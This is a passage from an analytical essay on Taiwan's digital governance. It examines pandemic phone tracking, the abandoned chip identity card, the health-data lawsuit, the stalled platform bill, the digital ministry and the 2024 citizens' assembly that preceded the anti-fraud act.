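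At the end of 2020 the authorities extended the fence to people who had finished quarantine but were still monitoring their own health. If one of their phones appeared near a New Year's Eve event, the system alerted the organisers. Premier Su said on 4 January 2021 that such monitoring did not violate human rights, according to Focus Taiwan's *E-monitoring of quarantined persons no breach of human rights* (2021). In July 2022 a third version let officials obtain the past movements of someone they suspected of breaking isolation, under rules in the Central Epidemic Command Center's *COVID-19受管制對象足跡資料調取作業（電子圍籬 3.0）* (2022).

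The fence's legal basis was weak. The Control Yuan's *調查報告* (investigation report) followed a complaint that the articles of the disease-control law cited for the fence did not authorise officials to track people by their phone numbers. According to Lee and Kuo (2024) in *Can Digital Democracy Guard Citizens' Safety?*, the investigators found in 2022 that the authorities had introduced some measures hastily, before issuing proper guidance, and had relied too heavily on general clauses. They also found that emergency practices were becoming normal.

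People in isolation had little success in court. In 2022 the Taipei District Court found that the city health department's oral isolation orders were so defective that they were void. But it held that the applicants had not lost their liberty, and dismissed their requests for release. In the law review article *電子圍籬作為拘禁措施與提審案件之審查範圍*, 劉 (2023) calls this incoherent and argues that phone tracking backed by heavy fines puts enough psychological pressure on people to count as detention.

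### Checking in by text message

Taiwan's outbreak worsened in May 2021, and shops and offices had to record their visitors. The cabinet worked with the mobile companies to introduce a check-in system to replace paper lists. Visitors scanned a code at the door, or typed the number printed beside it, and sent it by text to 1922, the epidemic hotline. Tang names contact tracing and the mask maps among the projects that government and civic technologists worked on together.

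According to Lee and Kuo, the system stored only the phone number, the venue's code and the time of entry. If someone tested positive, health officials could ask the mobile companies for that person's check-ins. Lee and Kuo say that data in the government's tracking systems had to be deleted after 28 days, that for the fence this period began when quarantine ended, and that people could ask for earlier removal.

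Officials had promised to use the texts only against the epidemic. In June, a Taichung District Court judge who handled warrant requests wrote in a newspaper that police had used a suspect's check-in texts to work out where the suspect had been. The police had included this information in a search warrant application, according to *國家可以窺探人民隱私嗎？* (王, 2022). The National Communications Commission replied that the service was only for epidemic work, and the command centre running the pandemic response repeated the promise.

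Freedom House treats the judge's account as an allegation, while Lee and Kuo treat it as established. The account is credible, because a judge who reviews warrant applications sees what the police put in them. The officials may also have been honest. Taiwanese police can get a court's permission to intercept a suspect's communications, and a check-in was an ordinary text message, so they might have read it without asking for the health authorities' records. If so, the officials' promise covered the database but not messages being sent to it. 王 also notes that no statute explicitly mentioned the check-in system, so the limit on what the data could be used for rested mainly on officials' word.

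### Lee and Kuo's two tests

Lee and Kuo ask whether all this was digital democracy or digital surveillance, since both use the same tools. They propose two tests, which are whether the law prevents the state from abusing people's private data and whether civil society helps build the systems. They rely on official documents, research and newspapers because they found it too difficult to arrange interviews during the pandemic.

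Lee and Kuo are largely positive about participation, because volunteers worked on maps and charts before the government formally announced its own technology programme. They are much more doubtful about the law. The data protection act dated from 1995 and had last changed in 2015, and the Control Yuan's criticisms suggested that the rules did not adequately protect people's rights. They also worry about companies, because banks were connecting to a government service for sharing personal records and there was little public discussion of what mobile companies did with the location data they handled. They conclude that digital democracy is an "essentially contested concept", one whose proper use people will always dispute, and that in Taiwan its practice unintentionally invites surveillance.

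Applying the tests to one system at a time gives a clearer conclusion. Volunteers helped build the mask maps, which showed pharmacies' mask stocks, not people's movements. The electronic fence came from a regulator, a security department and mobile companies, and investigators found its legal basis inadequate. The check-in system falls between the two. It collected little data and kept it only briefly, but no law explicitly authorized it.

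Lee and Kuo cite a 2020 survey in which 68.2 per cent of respondents valued public safety above individual privacy or freedom and 21.4 per cent took the opposite view, but public opinion does not settle the matter. Lee and Kuo think people accepted official data systems partly because civic engineers had helped to build them, but do not test this. If they are right, it is worrying that volunteers' good reputation would have made it easier for the government to introduce systems that volunteers had not designed.

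### What contained the virus

Taiwan had only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and some writers gave civic technology much of the credit. *How Civic Technology Can Help Stop a Pandemic*, by Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, calls civic technology the country's "strongest immune response". The Conversation called hacktivists the "unlikely heroes" of Taiwan's success.

*Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the first 50 days of the outbreak. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization. On 20 January, Taiwan opened its command centre, and airport staff sent a woman with symptoms straight to hospital, where she became the first confirmed case. Officials soon ordered 14 days of home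 quarantine for arrivals from Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province, and added travel histories to patients' insurance records so that doctors could see them.

By 18 February Taiwan had 22 confirmed cases, only five of them caught locally. The mask maps were then 12 days old, and the ration was still two masks a week.

Experience with SARS also mattered. That earlier coronavirus had infected 346 people in Taiwan in 2003 and killed 37, and it left behind airport temperature scanners, hospital procedures and a public used to wearing masks. Lin and colleagues mention the mask app in one sentence. Two of the seven worked for Taiwan's disease-control agency, so they had reason to emphasise the agency's role, but the dates of the border checks and quarantine orders do not depend on their judgement.

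Volunteers and internet users made some difference. On 31 December, a senior health official noticed the outbreak through a popular post on PTT, Taiwan's largest online message board. That may have helped more than any later app, though it required only a forum and an official who read it. The Consilience Project argues that the central measures worked because an informed public supported them. This is plausible, but people can cooperate with quarantine without civic software.

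The Foreign Affairs essay also describes a platform where people voluntarily reported symptoms and could check whether they had crossed paths with infected passengers from the Diamond Princess cruise ship. It says the guiding principle was "not top-down control but mutual respect and cooperation". Freedom House reports that after the outbreak on the ship, the government obtained phone location data on more than 600,000 people from mobile companies.

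### From 9 per cent to 70 per cent

Another popular claim, that digital participation raised trust in Taiwan's government from 9 per cent in 2014 to about 70 per cent in 2020, relies on figures that measure different things. In the interview with Haddock, Tang identifies the 9 per cent as President Ma Ying-jeou's approval rating, whereas trust in government also covers courts, civil servants and the police. The Conversation reported in 2020 that 91 per cent of citizens were satisfied with the command centre even though overall trust in government was low.

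The president had also changed, from Ma of the KMT to Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP, who by 2020 had been in office for four years and had just won re-election. Comparing an unpopular president at the end of a long dispute with a rival party's president during a successful pandemic response provides very little evidence about participation platforms.

The years in between are a better test of whether participation was driving approval. Join was growing and the participation officers were holding most of their meetings, yet by Tang's account approval fell to about 30 per cent as Tsai pushed through disputed labour and pension reforms. It reached 70 per cent only when the government was keeping the virus out.

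Tang's explanation reverses the popular claim. In 2014 almost any proposal had more legitimacy than a president with 9 per cent approval, so officials were open to outsiders' ideas. In 2020 a volunteer project had no realistic chance of being more popular than the command centre. The command centre therefore set the targets, first for masks and later for vaccination, and civic groups worked on meeting them fairly. They helped rural residents get masks and built dashboards showing which vaccines people in each age group and district preferred, but they did not propose a different policy. Human rights groups did object to the phone tracking, but they faced the same popular government and the tracking continued.

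## The identity card, health data and platform bill: when society stopped the state

The corridor theory depends on cases in which society restrains the state, as happened three times in Taiwan in 2021 and 2022. In January 2021 the government gave up its plan to make every citizen carry an identity card with a chip, which researchers, lawyers and rights groups had opposed. It had kept tracking phones during the same pandemic despite objections from human rights groups. In August 2022 the government partly lost a ten-year dispute over research on medical records, and a week later its media regulator put a bill on internet platforms on hold.

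### A chip in every identity card

All Taiwanese citizens must have an identity card, and governments had twice failed to expand the card system. In 1998 the Control Yuan censured a plan for a card that would also have held health insurance data, fingerprints and electronic money. In 2005 Taiwan's constitutional judges struck down a rule that required people to give their fingerprints to get a card. A lawyer in that case later recalled that DPP legislators led by Lai Ching-te had brought it, with frequent help from Tsai Ing-wen. By December 2018 Tsai was president and Lai was premier. The Ministry of the Interior's *數位身分識別證(New eID)*, the official plan for the chip card, records that Lai told ministries to prioritize replacing everyone's card with a digital one.

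The new card would have combined the paper card with the Citizen Digital Certificate, an optional card for signing documents and using government services online. Its chip had four zones. The first contained the holder's registered neighbourhood, the second was "public", the third was encrypted and the fourth contained the certificate. Once the holder entered a code, any organisation's software could read the first two zones, but only bodies authorised by the interior ministry could read the third. A separate network called T-Road would let government agencies exchange the records they already had. The budget was NT$4.89 billion.

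In arguing for the card, the ministry said that too few people could use online services. It had issued about 6.5 million certificates in the 15 years to November 2018, but only a little over 4 million were still valid. The cabinet's secretary-general, Li Meng-yen, told reporters that 128 countries used chip-based or digital cards and that Taiwanese people already carried chips in their passports and health insurance cards, according to Taipei Times. The ministry promised a chip with a high security rating, made by TSMC, and said that people could leave out the certificate, Taiwan News reported. The legislature's legal research office thought existing laws were sufficient and complained that critics had not said exactly what was wrong with them.

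The most detailed reply came from Academia Sinica's Information Law Center, which brought together lawyers, computer scientists and sociologists. They published *數位時代下的國民身分證與身分識別政策建議書* (2020), a set of policy recommendations on identity cards. They pointed out that TSMC's involvement secured only one step in producing the card. Outside firms would design the chip, write its operating system and supply the machines that loaded people's data onto it. The card readers didn't have to be certified either, and a Chinese-made one cost about NT$80, against NT$550 for a certified Taiwanese model.

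Theft of identity data is harder to detect than tampering with the transport chip cards that people already trusted, and that the ministry's supporters could cite as a precedent. When someone alters the balance on a transport card, the operator can investigate because its accounts no longer add up, but stolen identity data can circulate for years before anyone notices.

Wu Jieh-min, a sociologist on the team, traced the business ties of Chunghwa Telecom, which had won the contract for the card's computer system. One of its subsidiaries owned a firm that built systems for Chinese banks. Wu argued that Beijing could use such business to pressure Chunghwa, but he had not shown that any data had leaked. Chunghwa replied that its own staff would write the core system and that the subsidiary, which maintained the existing household registration system, could not obtain citizens' data.

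The researchers also accepted part of the ministry's case on surveillance. Services would check a certificate against a downloaded list of cancelled ones, so the ministry could not track card use in real time. But every agency or company that read a card could record exactly who had used it and when. German law restricts the linking of such records, and Estonia lets citizens see which agency looked at their data and why. Taiwan's interior ministry offered only verbal promises and a general data protection law.

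The ministry said the Household Registration Act already authorised a chip because it lets the ministry decide the card's "format". Chiou Wen-tsong, the center's director, replied that by this reasoning the ministry could implant the next version under people's skin and call that a change of format too. The researchers also relied on the 2005 ruling, which allowed the state to collect fingerprints on a large scale only if a law stated the purpose and banned other uses. The ministry planned to store photographs at 600 dots per inch, sharp enough for facial recognition, without any such law.

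This concern had a basis, because police already used a mobile system that compared faces with the photographs people had submitted for their paper cards. The Control Yuan, which investigated the card project, counted 1.6 million comparisons between 2015 and 2019. The police said officers needed the person's consent and used the results only to narrow down who someone might be. The investigators also found that government systems had too few people protecting them. The law required agencies to have 1,678 dedicated security staff, but only 685 people held permanent posts.

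### How the card was stopped

Rights groups turned these objections into three demands: a law that let people refuse the chip and regulated its risks, an independent data protection authority, and a halt to the project until both existed. Ho (2020), of the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, set out these demands in an article for the Open Culture Foundation.

In November 2020 the legislature froze nearly half of the card's budget, according to Apple Daily Taiwan's *Self-congratulation of Ministry of the Interior* (2020). The DPP had a majority, so the freeze probably needed some of its votes. That month, more than 50 professionals and the Taiwan Association for Human Rights sued to stop the ministry from forcing people to switch to the card.

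The ministry made concessions on the design by reducing the resolution of the photographs, dropping contactless reading and letting people decline the certificate when they applied. The trial planned for January 2021 still did not go ahead. Local governments pulled out until only the city of Hsinchu was left, and Hsinchu withdrew on 26 December. On 21 January the cabinet suspended the card until Taiwan had a specific law for it. Euroview's *MOI halts eID plan* (2021) reports that the ministry attributed the decision to grave concerns among the public, experts and civic groups.

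The Control Yuan, which published its findings that March, says the ministry did not admit that it needed stronger laws until the trial cities had withdrawn and the cabinet had taken a position. The researchers therefore influenced the outcome through politicians who could refuse money or cooperation. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the Taipei High Administrative Court dismissed it on 10 May 2023. According to the Judicial Reform Foundation, which organised the volunteer lawyers, the court's reason was that the government had already suspended the project. In 2024 the Constitutional Court declined to hear a related petition from someone seeking the right to a card without electronic data. So no court has decided whether a compulsory chip card would be constitutional, and a future cabinet could try again once it had passed a law.

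The state continued to pursue digital identity. In February 2022 the interior ministry launched a voluntary certificate for mobile phones, which now works with more than 238 public services. AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan's Push to Digitize National IDs* (2025) describes this certificate and a digital wallet that the digital ministry presented in March 2025. The wallet is designed to avoid collecting everyone's data in one place. The government lost time and faced compensation claims from contractors, but it could still build much of what it wanted without making it compulsory.

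The Taiwan Association for Human Rights has since sued the interior ministry over a leak of household registration data that the group says covered nearly the whole population. The leak makes critics' doubts about the ministry's ability to protect such data more convincing, although it involved the existing register and so doesn't show that the chip card would have failed.

### The suit over medical records

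Taiwan launched its national health insurance in 1995, and the state soon saw that the insurer's records could be useful for more than paying claims. In 1998 it commissioned a research database, and in 2000 researchers gained access to files with patients' names removed. Because nearly everyone belongs to the scheme, the records also cover people whom other medical studies often miss. In a brief to the Constitutional Court, the Taiwan Public Health Association argued that clinical research tends to concentrate on people of higher social standing, while data on the whole population can reveal inequalities in health. It also said that ethics reviews and the removal of identifying details already met international standards.

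In 2012 seven human rights advocates asked the insurer to restrict the use of their data. It refused, and they sued. They lost in the administrative courts in 2017, according to The Diplomat's *How Asia’s Digital Governance Beacon Balances Data Privacy and the Public Good* (2022). They did not think removing names was enough. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights (2022) argues that combining large datasets makes it easier to identify the person behind a record, even without a name.

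On 12 August 2022, the Constitutional Court upheld the clause in the data protection act that lets government agencies and academic institutions use sensitive data for necessary statistics or research on health care, public health or crime prevention. But it found the legal protection for the health database inadequate, as Juang and Niu explain in *Constitutional Court Found National Health Insurance Database Lacking Proper Privacy Protection*. Taiwan had no independent body to supervise the use of personal data, and people had no right to withdraw their records from research. The court gave the government three years to correct this.

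The ruling allowed researchers to continue using the database, but the insurer could no longer treat a patient's objection as irrelevant. Lawyers and rights advocates had won on points of law, so they needed less engineering knowledge than the opponents of the identity card, but it took them ten years.

The lack of an independent supervisor affected more than health data. Ministries and local governments oversaw data protection in their own fields, so they sometimes supervised themselves. At an Academia Sinica conference in 2020, the chair of the Open Culture Foundation cited Taipei's city government, which held residents' data and was also responsible for checking how it handled them. An independent commission could investigate an agency without reporting to the official who ran it.

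In May 2023 the legislature amended the data protection act to provide for such a commission, and a preparatory office opened that December. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan Amendment to Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) gives the court's ruling as the main reason the legislature passed a further amendment in October 2025. The president promulgated it on 11 November but left the starting date to the cabinet, according to K&L Gates' *New Developments in the Taiwan Personal Data Protection Act* (2026). As of 19 March 2026, the amendments were not in force and the commission still did not officially exist, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Taiwan*. The commission also needed a separate law to set up its organisation.

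On 12 August 2025, the day the court's deadline expired, people could begin applying to keep their insurance data out of academic research, Taipei Times reported. The legislature passed a separate law on health insurance data on 2 December, nearly four months after the deadline. According to Taipei Times, the law provides rules for managing the data and a right to opt out of sharing.

Of the three cases, health data is the best example of the state becoming both stronger and better constrained. Research on the database now has clearer legal support, and patients can refuse to take part. If those who opt out differ from everyone else in age, income or illness, the database will become less representative, which would weaken public health researchers' best argument for it. The larger weakness is that the independent commission that should supervise how agencies use the remaining data has been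 delayed and is not yet at work.

### The bill on internet platforms

The media regulator, the National Communications Commission (NCC), published its draft Digital Intermediary Services Act on 29 June 2022. An earlier version had gone to the legislature in 2017. The commission then rewrote it using the European Union's Digital Services Act as a model, according to Lee and Li's *The NCC announced a bill of the Digital Intermediary Service Act* (2022).

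The draft set different duties for five categories of online services. Platforms with more than 2.3 million users in Taiwan, roughly a tenth of the population, would have faced additional rules and fines of up to NT$10 million, Taipei Times reported. These included YouTube, Facebook and the Taiwanese forum Dcard. The commission wanted large platforms to be more accountable and more open about how they operated. It argued that fraud, disinformation and intimate images shared without consent had harmed many people, particularly women and children.

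In October 2021 police had arrested a YouTuber over a Telegram group that traded in fake pornographic videos with public figures' faces on them, and this supported the case for the bill. Hioe (2022) reports that advocates of internet freedom were divided over the bill.

The bill's most controversial part would have let the authorities ask the courts to restrict online content, including in an emergency. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), when danger is imminent, the court procedure can become so quick that it is little more than a formality. Many opposition politicians and civic groups saw this as close to censorship. The New Power Party, a small opposition party, warned that people could lose the freedom to criticise the government.

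Companies objected for other reasons. Three digital industry associations asked the government to halt the bill because its aims and targets were too vague, according to Euroview. E-commerce firms feared its definition of an intermediary was broad enough to include them. A poll by a foundation chaired by a KMT legislator found that more than 60 per cent of respondents opposed covering social media and giving the government greater oversight. PTS's *Poll Shows Opposition to Controversial Digital Law* reports that one question combined the two, so the poll cannot show how many would have supported rules for social media with less government control.

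Lin and Yang (2023), two lawyers involved in the identity card litigation, also opposed the draft. They accepted that the government could legitimately protect the conditions for free speech but thought this draft went too far. According to Verfassungsblog, it was worth looking again at the draft's proposal for a separate body through which the state would share regulation with others.

The commission put the consultation on hold on 19 August, seven weeks after publishing the draft. On 7 September it said it was "back to square one" and had no date for reintroducing the bill, according to Focus Taiwan's *'No timeline' for reintroducing bill on regulating internet content* (2022). After the DPP's losses in local elections that November, some people speculated that the bill had hurt the party. The NCC's chairman then said it would not push the bill in 2023 because there was no public consensus,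 as Taipei Times reported.

The commission retreated three months before the elections, so the immediate cause was public criticism, not the election result. The approaching elections may still have made ministers and legislators more sensitive to that criticism. The bill never reached a vote in the legislature, and no court ruled on it. Although the commission was formally independent, it could not continue with a bill that had so little public support.

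The commission came out of the dispute weaker. It had just created a department for internet communications, which now had no new law to enforce. An official said the department would offer platforms administrative guidance and work with government and industry. The problems that had prompted the bill remained, including those the later fraud law would address. Opponents had protected people from a power the government might have abused, but they had not replaced it with a safer way to help victims, and the corridor theory requires both.

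### What the participation platforms contributed

The interior ministry could say it had consulted the public on the identity card. It asked for comments on Join in January 2016 and spent six months in 2017 on what it called an open decision process, with a conference, two focus groups, a workshop and a telephone poll. It reported that nearly 70 per cent supported a chip card. It also reported at least 87 visits to experts, scholars and legislators, and 116 formal meetings.

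The Control Yuan concluded that these efforts had failed to identify the objections in time. The public did not learn the card's specific design until 2019, so people who answered in 2016 or 2017 could say little about the photographs, contractors or access to the zones. Many people might have liked the idea of a more useful card but still rejected the one the ministry later tried to issue.

The ministry also left too little time for criticism to change the plan. It wanted to replace every card before the 2022 local elections, so that polling staff would not have to check two kinds. It signed the contract to produce the cards in June 2019, before its consultants had finished their planning reports. When outside experts reviewed the results in February 2020, the ministry had already published its software requirements. At least one reviewer left in protest because it was too late to include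 the experts' advice.

Join played a part in the identity card dispute, but mostly as evidence the ministry could cite when it claimed to have listened. The health data campaign began in 2012, three years before Join or vTaiwan existed, and ended in a court with the power to set a deadline. For the platform bill, the regulator held at least three information sessions on a draft it had already written. It was still delaying the public hearing in late August, according to *Controversial digital law open for changes* (Shan, 2022). By then, critics had made their case through news conferences, industry statements and the press.

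The civic technology community still contributed people and an organisation. The Open Culture Foundation, which handles money for g0v's hackathons, helped with the lawsuit against the identity card. Its chair told the Academia Sinica conference that the foundation became involved after members tried to make the older digital certificate work on Linux and kept finding more problems. CL Kao, the g0v co-founder, also contributed a statement to the researchers' report. This is some evidence against the fear that g0v's closeness to the government had made its members unwilling to oppose it. They could contribute their knowledge to the dispute, but they needed legislators, cities and judges to win it.

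Audrey Tang sided partly with the critics and partly with the government. At the conference in July 2020, Tang told the critics that they had all, Tang included, signed the same international letter questioning digital identity schemes. In December Tang joined the interior minister on a livestream to explain the card, after suggesting that people worried about their privacy could cover parts of it with opaque tape. Tang gave more useful advice on oversight, saying that Taiwan should have an independent data protection authority before a serious violation occurred. Tang had been calling for one since 2014 or 2015 and expected to send a proposal to the legislature in its next session. The legislature did not provide for the authority until May 2023, nine months after the Constitutional Court had set its deadline.

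## The digital ministry and the citizens' assembly on deepfake fraud

Taiwan opened its Ministry of Digital Affairs on 27 August 2022, eight days after the media regulator put its bill on internet platforms on hold. The new ministry had no power over those platforms, and its first minister, Audrey Tang, had deliberately not sought any. Two years later it could fine Facebook and YouTube for leaving fraudulent advertisements online. Tang gives much of the credit to an online citizens' assembly in which 447 people discussed AI on a Saturday afternoon in March 2024. A law did follow the assembly, but the ministry's own records support much less of the story than Tang's later speeches suggest.

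### From promoter to regulator

The ministry combined units from four older bodies, which Tang listed in an interview on archive.tw recorded two months before the opening: the cabinet's Department of Cyber Security, the part of the National Communications Commission that dealt with satellites and network resilience, the National Development Council's data and online-service teams, and the economic ministry's offices for software and platform businesses. The law capped the staff at 598 and reserved 300 of those posts for people from outside the civil service. Because the ministry could not match TSMC's salaries, it let years of work on open-source software count towards the qualifications that determine an official's pay.

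Tang called the ministry "a regulator and licensor of none, but a promoter of many". The communications commission remained responsible for day-to-day regulation of radio spectrum, and the financial regulator for banking licences. The digital ministry could build systems for other ministries to share but could not veto their plans.

By 2025 Tang was describing the ministry differently, saying in the Haddock and Tang interview that it was unique in combining public services, cybersecurity and the oversight of large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. Both descriptions were fair when Tang gave them, because the ministry's powers had changed in between. It became the authority for large online advertising platforms only in April 2024, as Tang told technology companies that month in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment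 assembly*. The fraud law passed in July then gave it duties to enforce, backed by fines.

### Budgets, critics and two new ministers

Tang tried to keep digital projects from lapsing when a minister left by funding them as infrastructure. From 2024, open-source software that met the government's standards could draw on the same kind of funds as highways and bridges, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*. Tang argued that once parliament had approved a multi-year project, the next minister would be equally committed to finishing it.

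The ministry's performance report for 2025, *114年度施政績效報告*, gives figures for testing this. The special budget in the table includes the money from the national infrastructure programme.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget (NT$ million) | 5,561 | 7,101 | 5,822 |
| Special budget (NT$ million) | 8,062 | 7,805 | 4,690 |
| Total (NT$ million) | 13,623 | 14,906 | 10,512 |
| Staff in December | 547 | 514 | 509 |

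Tang left in May 2024. In the following year's budget, the special funds, which Tang had considered the safest, fell by 40 per cent, while the regular funds fell by 18 per cent. Some of the decline is normal when construction ends. But budget cuts stopped two of the ministry's 44 monitored projects at the start of 2025, and the two projects resumed only after a supplementary budget passed in August.

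Tang's argument works better for projects the ministry had already started building. According to its October 2025 report to the legislature, the ministry was still running the 196 emergency satellite sites set up in 2024. The digital wallet, also begun in 2024, entered trial use in December 2025 and had 91,000 downloads. But an infrastructure budget doesn't make a successor keep consulting the public.

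The ministry has lost staff every year since 2023, and it attributes part of its underspending in 2025 to vacancies it could not fill.

Critics of the digital ministry complained that it did too little for the money, especially about fraud. In mid-2024 they demanded quarterly progress reports, and the ministry reproduced their complaint at the start of its report that July. They had reviewed its budget and the cabinet's anti-fraud plan and concluded that the ministry had "no sense of presence". The plan mentioned the interior ministry 127 times, the justice ministry 99 times and the digital ministry 10 times. The critics also cited an online poll in which 81 per cent were dissatisfied with the digital ministry, the worst result for any ministry. Counting mentions is a crude measure and online polls are unreliable, but the complaint shows how little credit the ministry was getting for its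 work on fraud a few months after the assembly.

Huang Yen-nun, who succeeded Tang, made fraud the first of three priorities, ahead of digital resilience and the digital economy, according to the ministry's March 2025 report. Lin Yi-jing, minister since September 2025, has four priorities, with the AI industry first and fraud third. The ministry lends AI start-ups computing power from a pool of 40 specialised chips, which it plans to expand to 140, and the cabinet has put it in charge of the AI bill. Its programme for volunteer teams continues on a small scale. In 2025, 32 teams applied to work with four local governments on problems such as pooling disaster data in Tainan. The ministry has become more of an ordinary economic ministry than the one Tang described in 2022, though with more power over companies.

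### The assembly of 23 March 2024

Fake celebrity endorsements were a serious problem by the time of the assembly. In the second half of 2023, police asked platforms to remove about 50,000 advertisements for frauds and investment scams, more than 90 per cent of them on Facebook, the Taipei Times reported. Many of the advertisements used the faces of business leaders or stock-market experts.

The assembly had a broader and vaguer subject, which was how large platforms should use AI to promote "information integrity", meaning information people can trust to be accurate. It was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced material and time to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. The digital ministry commissioned it from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

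The ministry describes the procedure in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. It used 111, the short number reserved for official messages, to send 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers, and received 1,760 valid replies. The organisers chose people from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region. They also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals through companies and social networks. In all, 447 people took part in 44 groups, 12 made up of digital practitioners and 32 of general citizens. Liu (2024) reports in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 436 of the participants stayed throughout and completed both surveys.

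Participants had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, which seven scholars had reviewed, and watched two videos of about four and a half minutes. They then met on Stanford's online platform in groups of about ten. Software limited speaking time, kept a queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and transcribed the discussion. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the same four topics as the ministry:

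1. Should platforms regulate themselves more, or should the government supervise them more?
2. How should platforms use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity?
3. How should they use AI to help users maintain it?
4. How should they use AI to raise standards?

Random text messages did not produce a fully representative sample of Taiwan's population. Fewer than 1 per cent of the messages led to a valid reply. About 88 per cent of participants had at least a college degree, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 per cent of the workforce. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which would not correct for education. People who are comfortable with technology may judge AI differently from retired people, who make up about a third of fraud victims according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime*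 (2025).

### Opinions before and after

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as agreement. It published the final percentages and how much they had changed, so readers can calculate the earlier ones.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |
| Platforms should require users to label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
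| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
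| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Most of the proposals started with very high support and lost a little of it. On the first topic, participants were asked to choose between self-regulation and government supervision, but at least 71 per cent must have agreed with both, since 85.3 per cent gave platforms the main responsibility and 86.2 per cent gave it to the government. These answers are strong evidence that participants wanted somebody to act, but they don't show clearly whether that should be the platforms or the government.

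The only large change in opinion was on whether platforms should disclose their algorithms. Support fell from 83 per cent before the discussion to 56 per cent afterwards. The same idea lost support at vTaiwan's much smaller workshop that December. The reason is unclear in both cases. Participants may have learned that disclosure would help people who want to evade detection, or an expert may have been especially persuasive. The result at least shows that the assembly could change minds and that participants did not simply approve every proposal they were given.

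Participants' knowledge scores rose by about half a correct answer on average. The share who trusted the ministry rose from 59 to 68 per cent. The share who said AI had a positive effect on their daily lives also rose, as did the share who said it had a negative one. The organisers compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of these shifts could come from answering the same questions twice in one afternoon.

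### What the assembly concluded

Tang now describes the outcome as a package of three measures, which Tang's website lists as labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing down services that do not comply. Tang says that all three passed a final vote, that more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the package, and that the other 15 per cent could live with it. In another archive.tw transcript, Tang says a language model assembled the package from the groups' ideas.

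The ministry's news release at the time, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, lists a different set of three conclusions: the public should help write AI rules and penalties; platforms should identify reliable information or offer ways to verify it; and platforms should manage information and security so that people can choose trustworthy services. When Tang met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April, the list had changed again: platforms should label AI-generated answers and cite their sources, suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and attach marks of origin to AI-generated pictures and video.

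Only Tang's later list resembles a law against fraudulent advertising. None of the ministry's published survey results concerns paid advertisements, the identity of advertisers or compensation for victims. The ministry, the university and Stanford also do not mention a vote on a package in their accounts. The 85 per cent most likely comes from the first topic, where support for the four proposals ended between 83.5 and 86.2 per cent. If so, it measured agreement with separate and partly competing statements. The remaining 15 per cent had given a score of 5 or less, which included both neutral and opposed people. There is no sign that anyone asked them whether they could live with the result.

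Participants could still have suggested Tang's three measures in their groups. The ministry's summary of their concerns includes how to penalize foreign companies effectively and whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. But Tang's claim in an archive.tw transcript that "these were not my ministerial ideas" is hard to accept for two of the three. Days before the assembly, Tang told the Global Taiwan Institute's visitors that the ministry would extend identity checks that year from political advertisements to all advertisements, and that Facebook was already liable if it knowingly advertised an investment scam and a victim lost money.

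### How the fraud act came about

Several parts of the later law had predecessors. In 2023 the legislature unanimously raised the maximum sentence for fraud using computer-generated images or voices to seven years, as Shan reported in *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*. Platforms also already had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation, according to Chung and Chung in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*. The later law extended this removal requirement beyond investment advertisements and raised the penalties.

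At the April meeting, the companies offered explanations but few firm promises. Google described its invisible watermark for AI images and a new labelling tool on YouTube, but could not say when penalties for creators would begin. OpenAI's representative pointed out that a screenshot removes the information attached to an image. Meta's representative argued that a labelled deepfake may be harmless and that a post can be harmful whether or not AI made it. Tang said that the meeting was not a conversation with a regulator, but that a forthcoming fraud act would include some of the measures.

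The cabinet approved its anti-fraud package on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the package on 12 and 16 July, and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July. Tang has sometimes said the law came two months after the assembly, but it took nearly four, which is still quick for a legislature the opposition controlled.

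The Ministry of Justice says that it drafted the package to carry out the cabinet's existing anti-fraud plan. Much of it has nothing to do with platforms. It raised sentences for large frauds to as much as 12 years and gave investigators a legal basis for new technical methods of surveillance. The act also puts duties on banks, telephone companies and online shops. For advertising platforms, Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* and the ministry's rules describe these main obligations:

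- Label advertisements as such, and show who commissioned and paid for them.
- Verify the identities of those people.
- Disclose when an advertisement uses a deepfake of a person.
- Adopt a fraud-prevention plan and publish a transparency report every year.
- Remove or restrict a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice.

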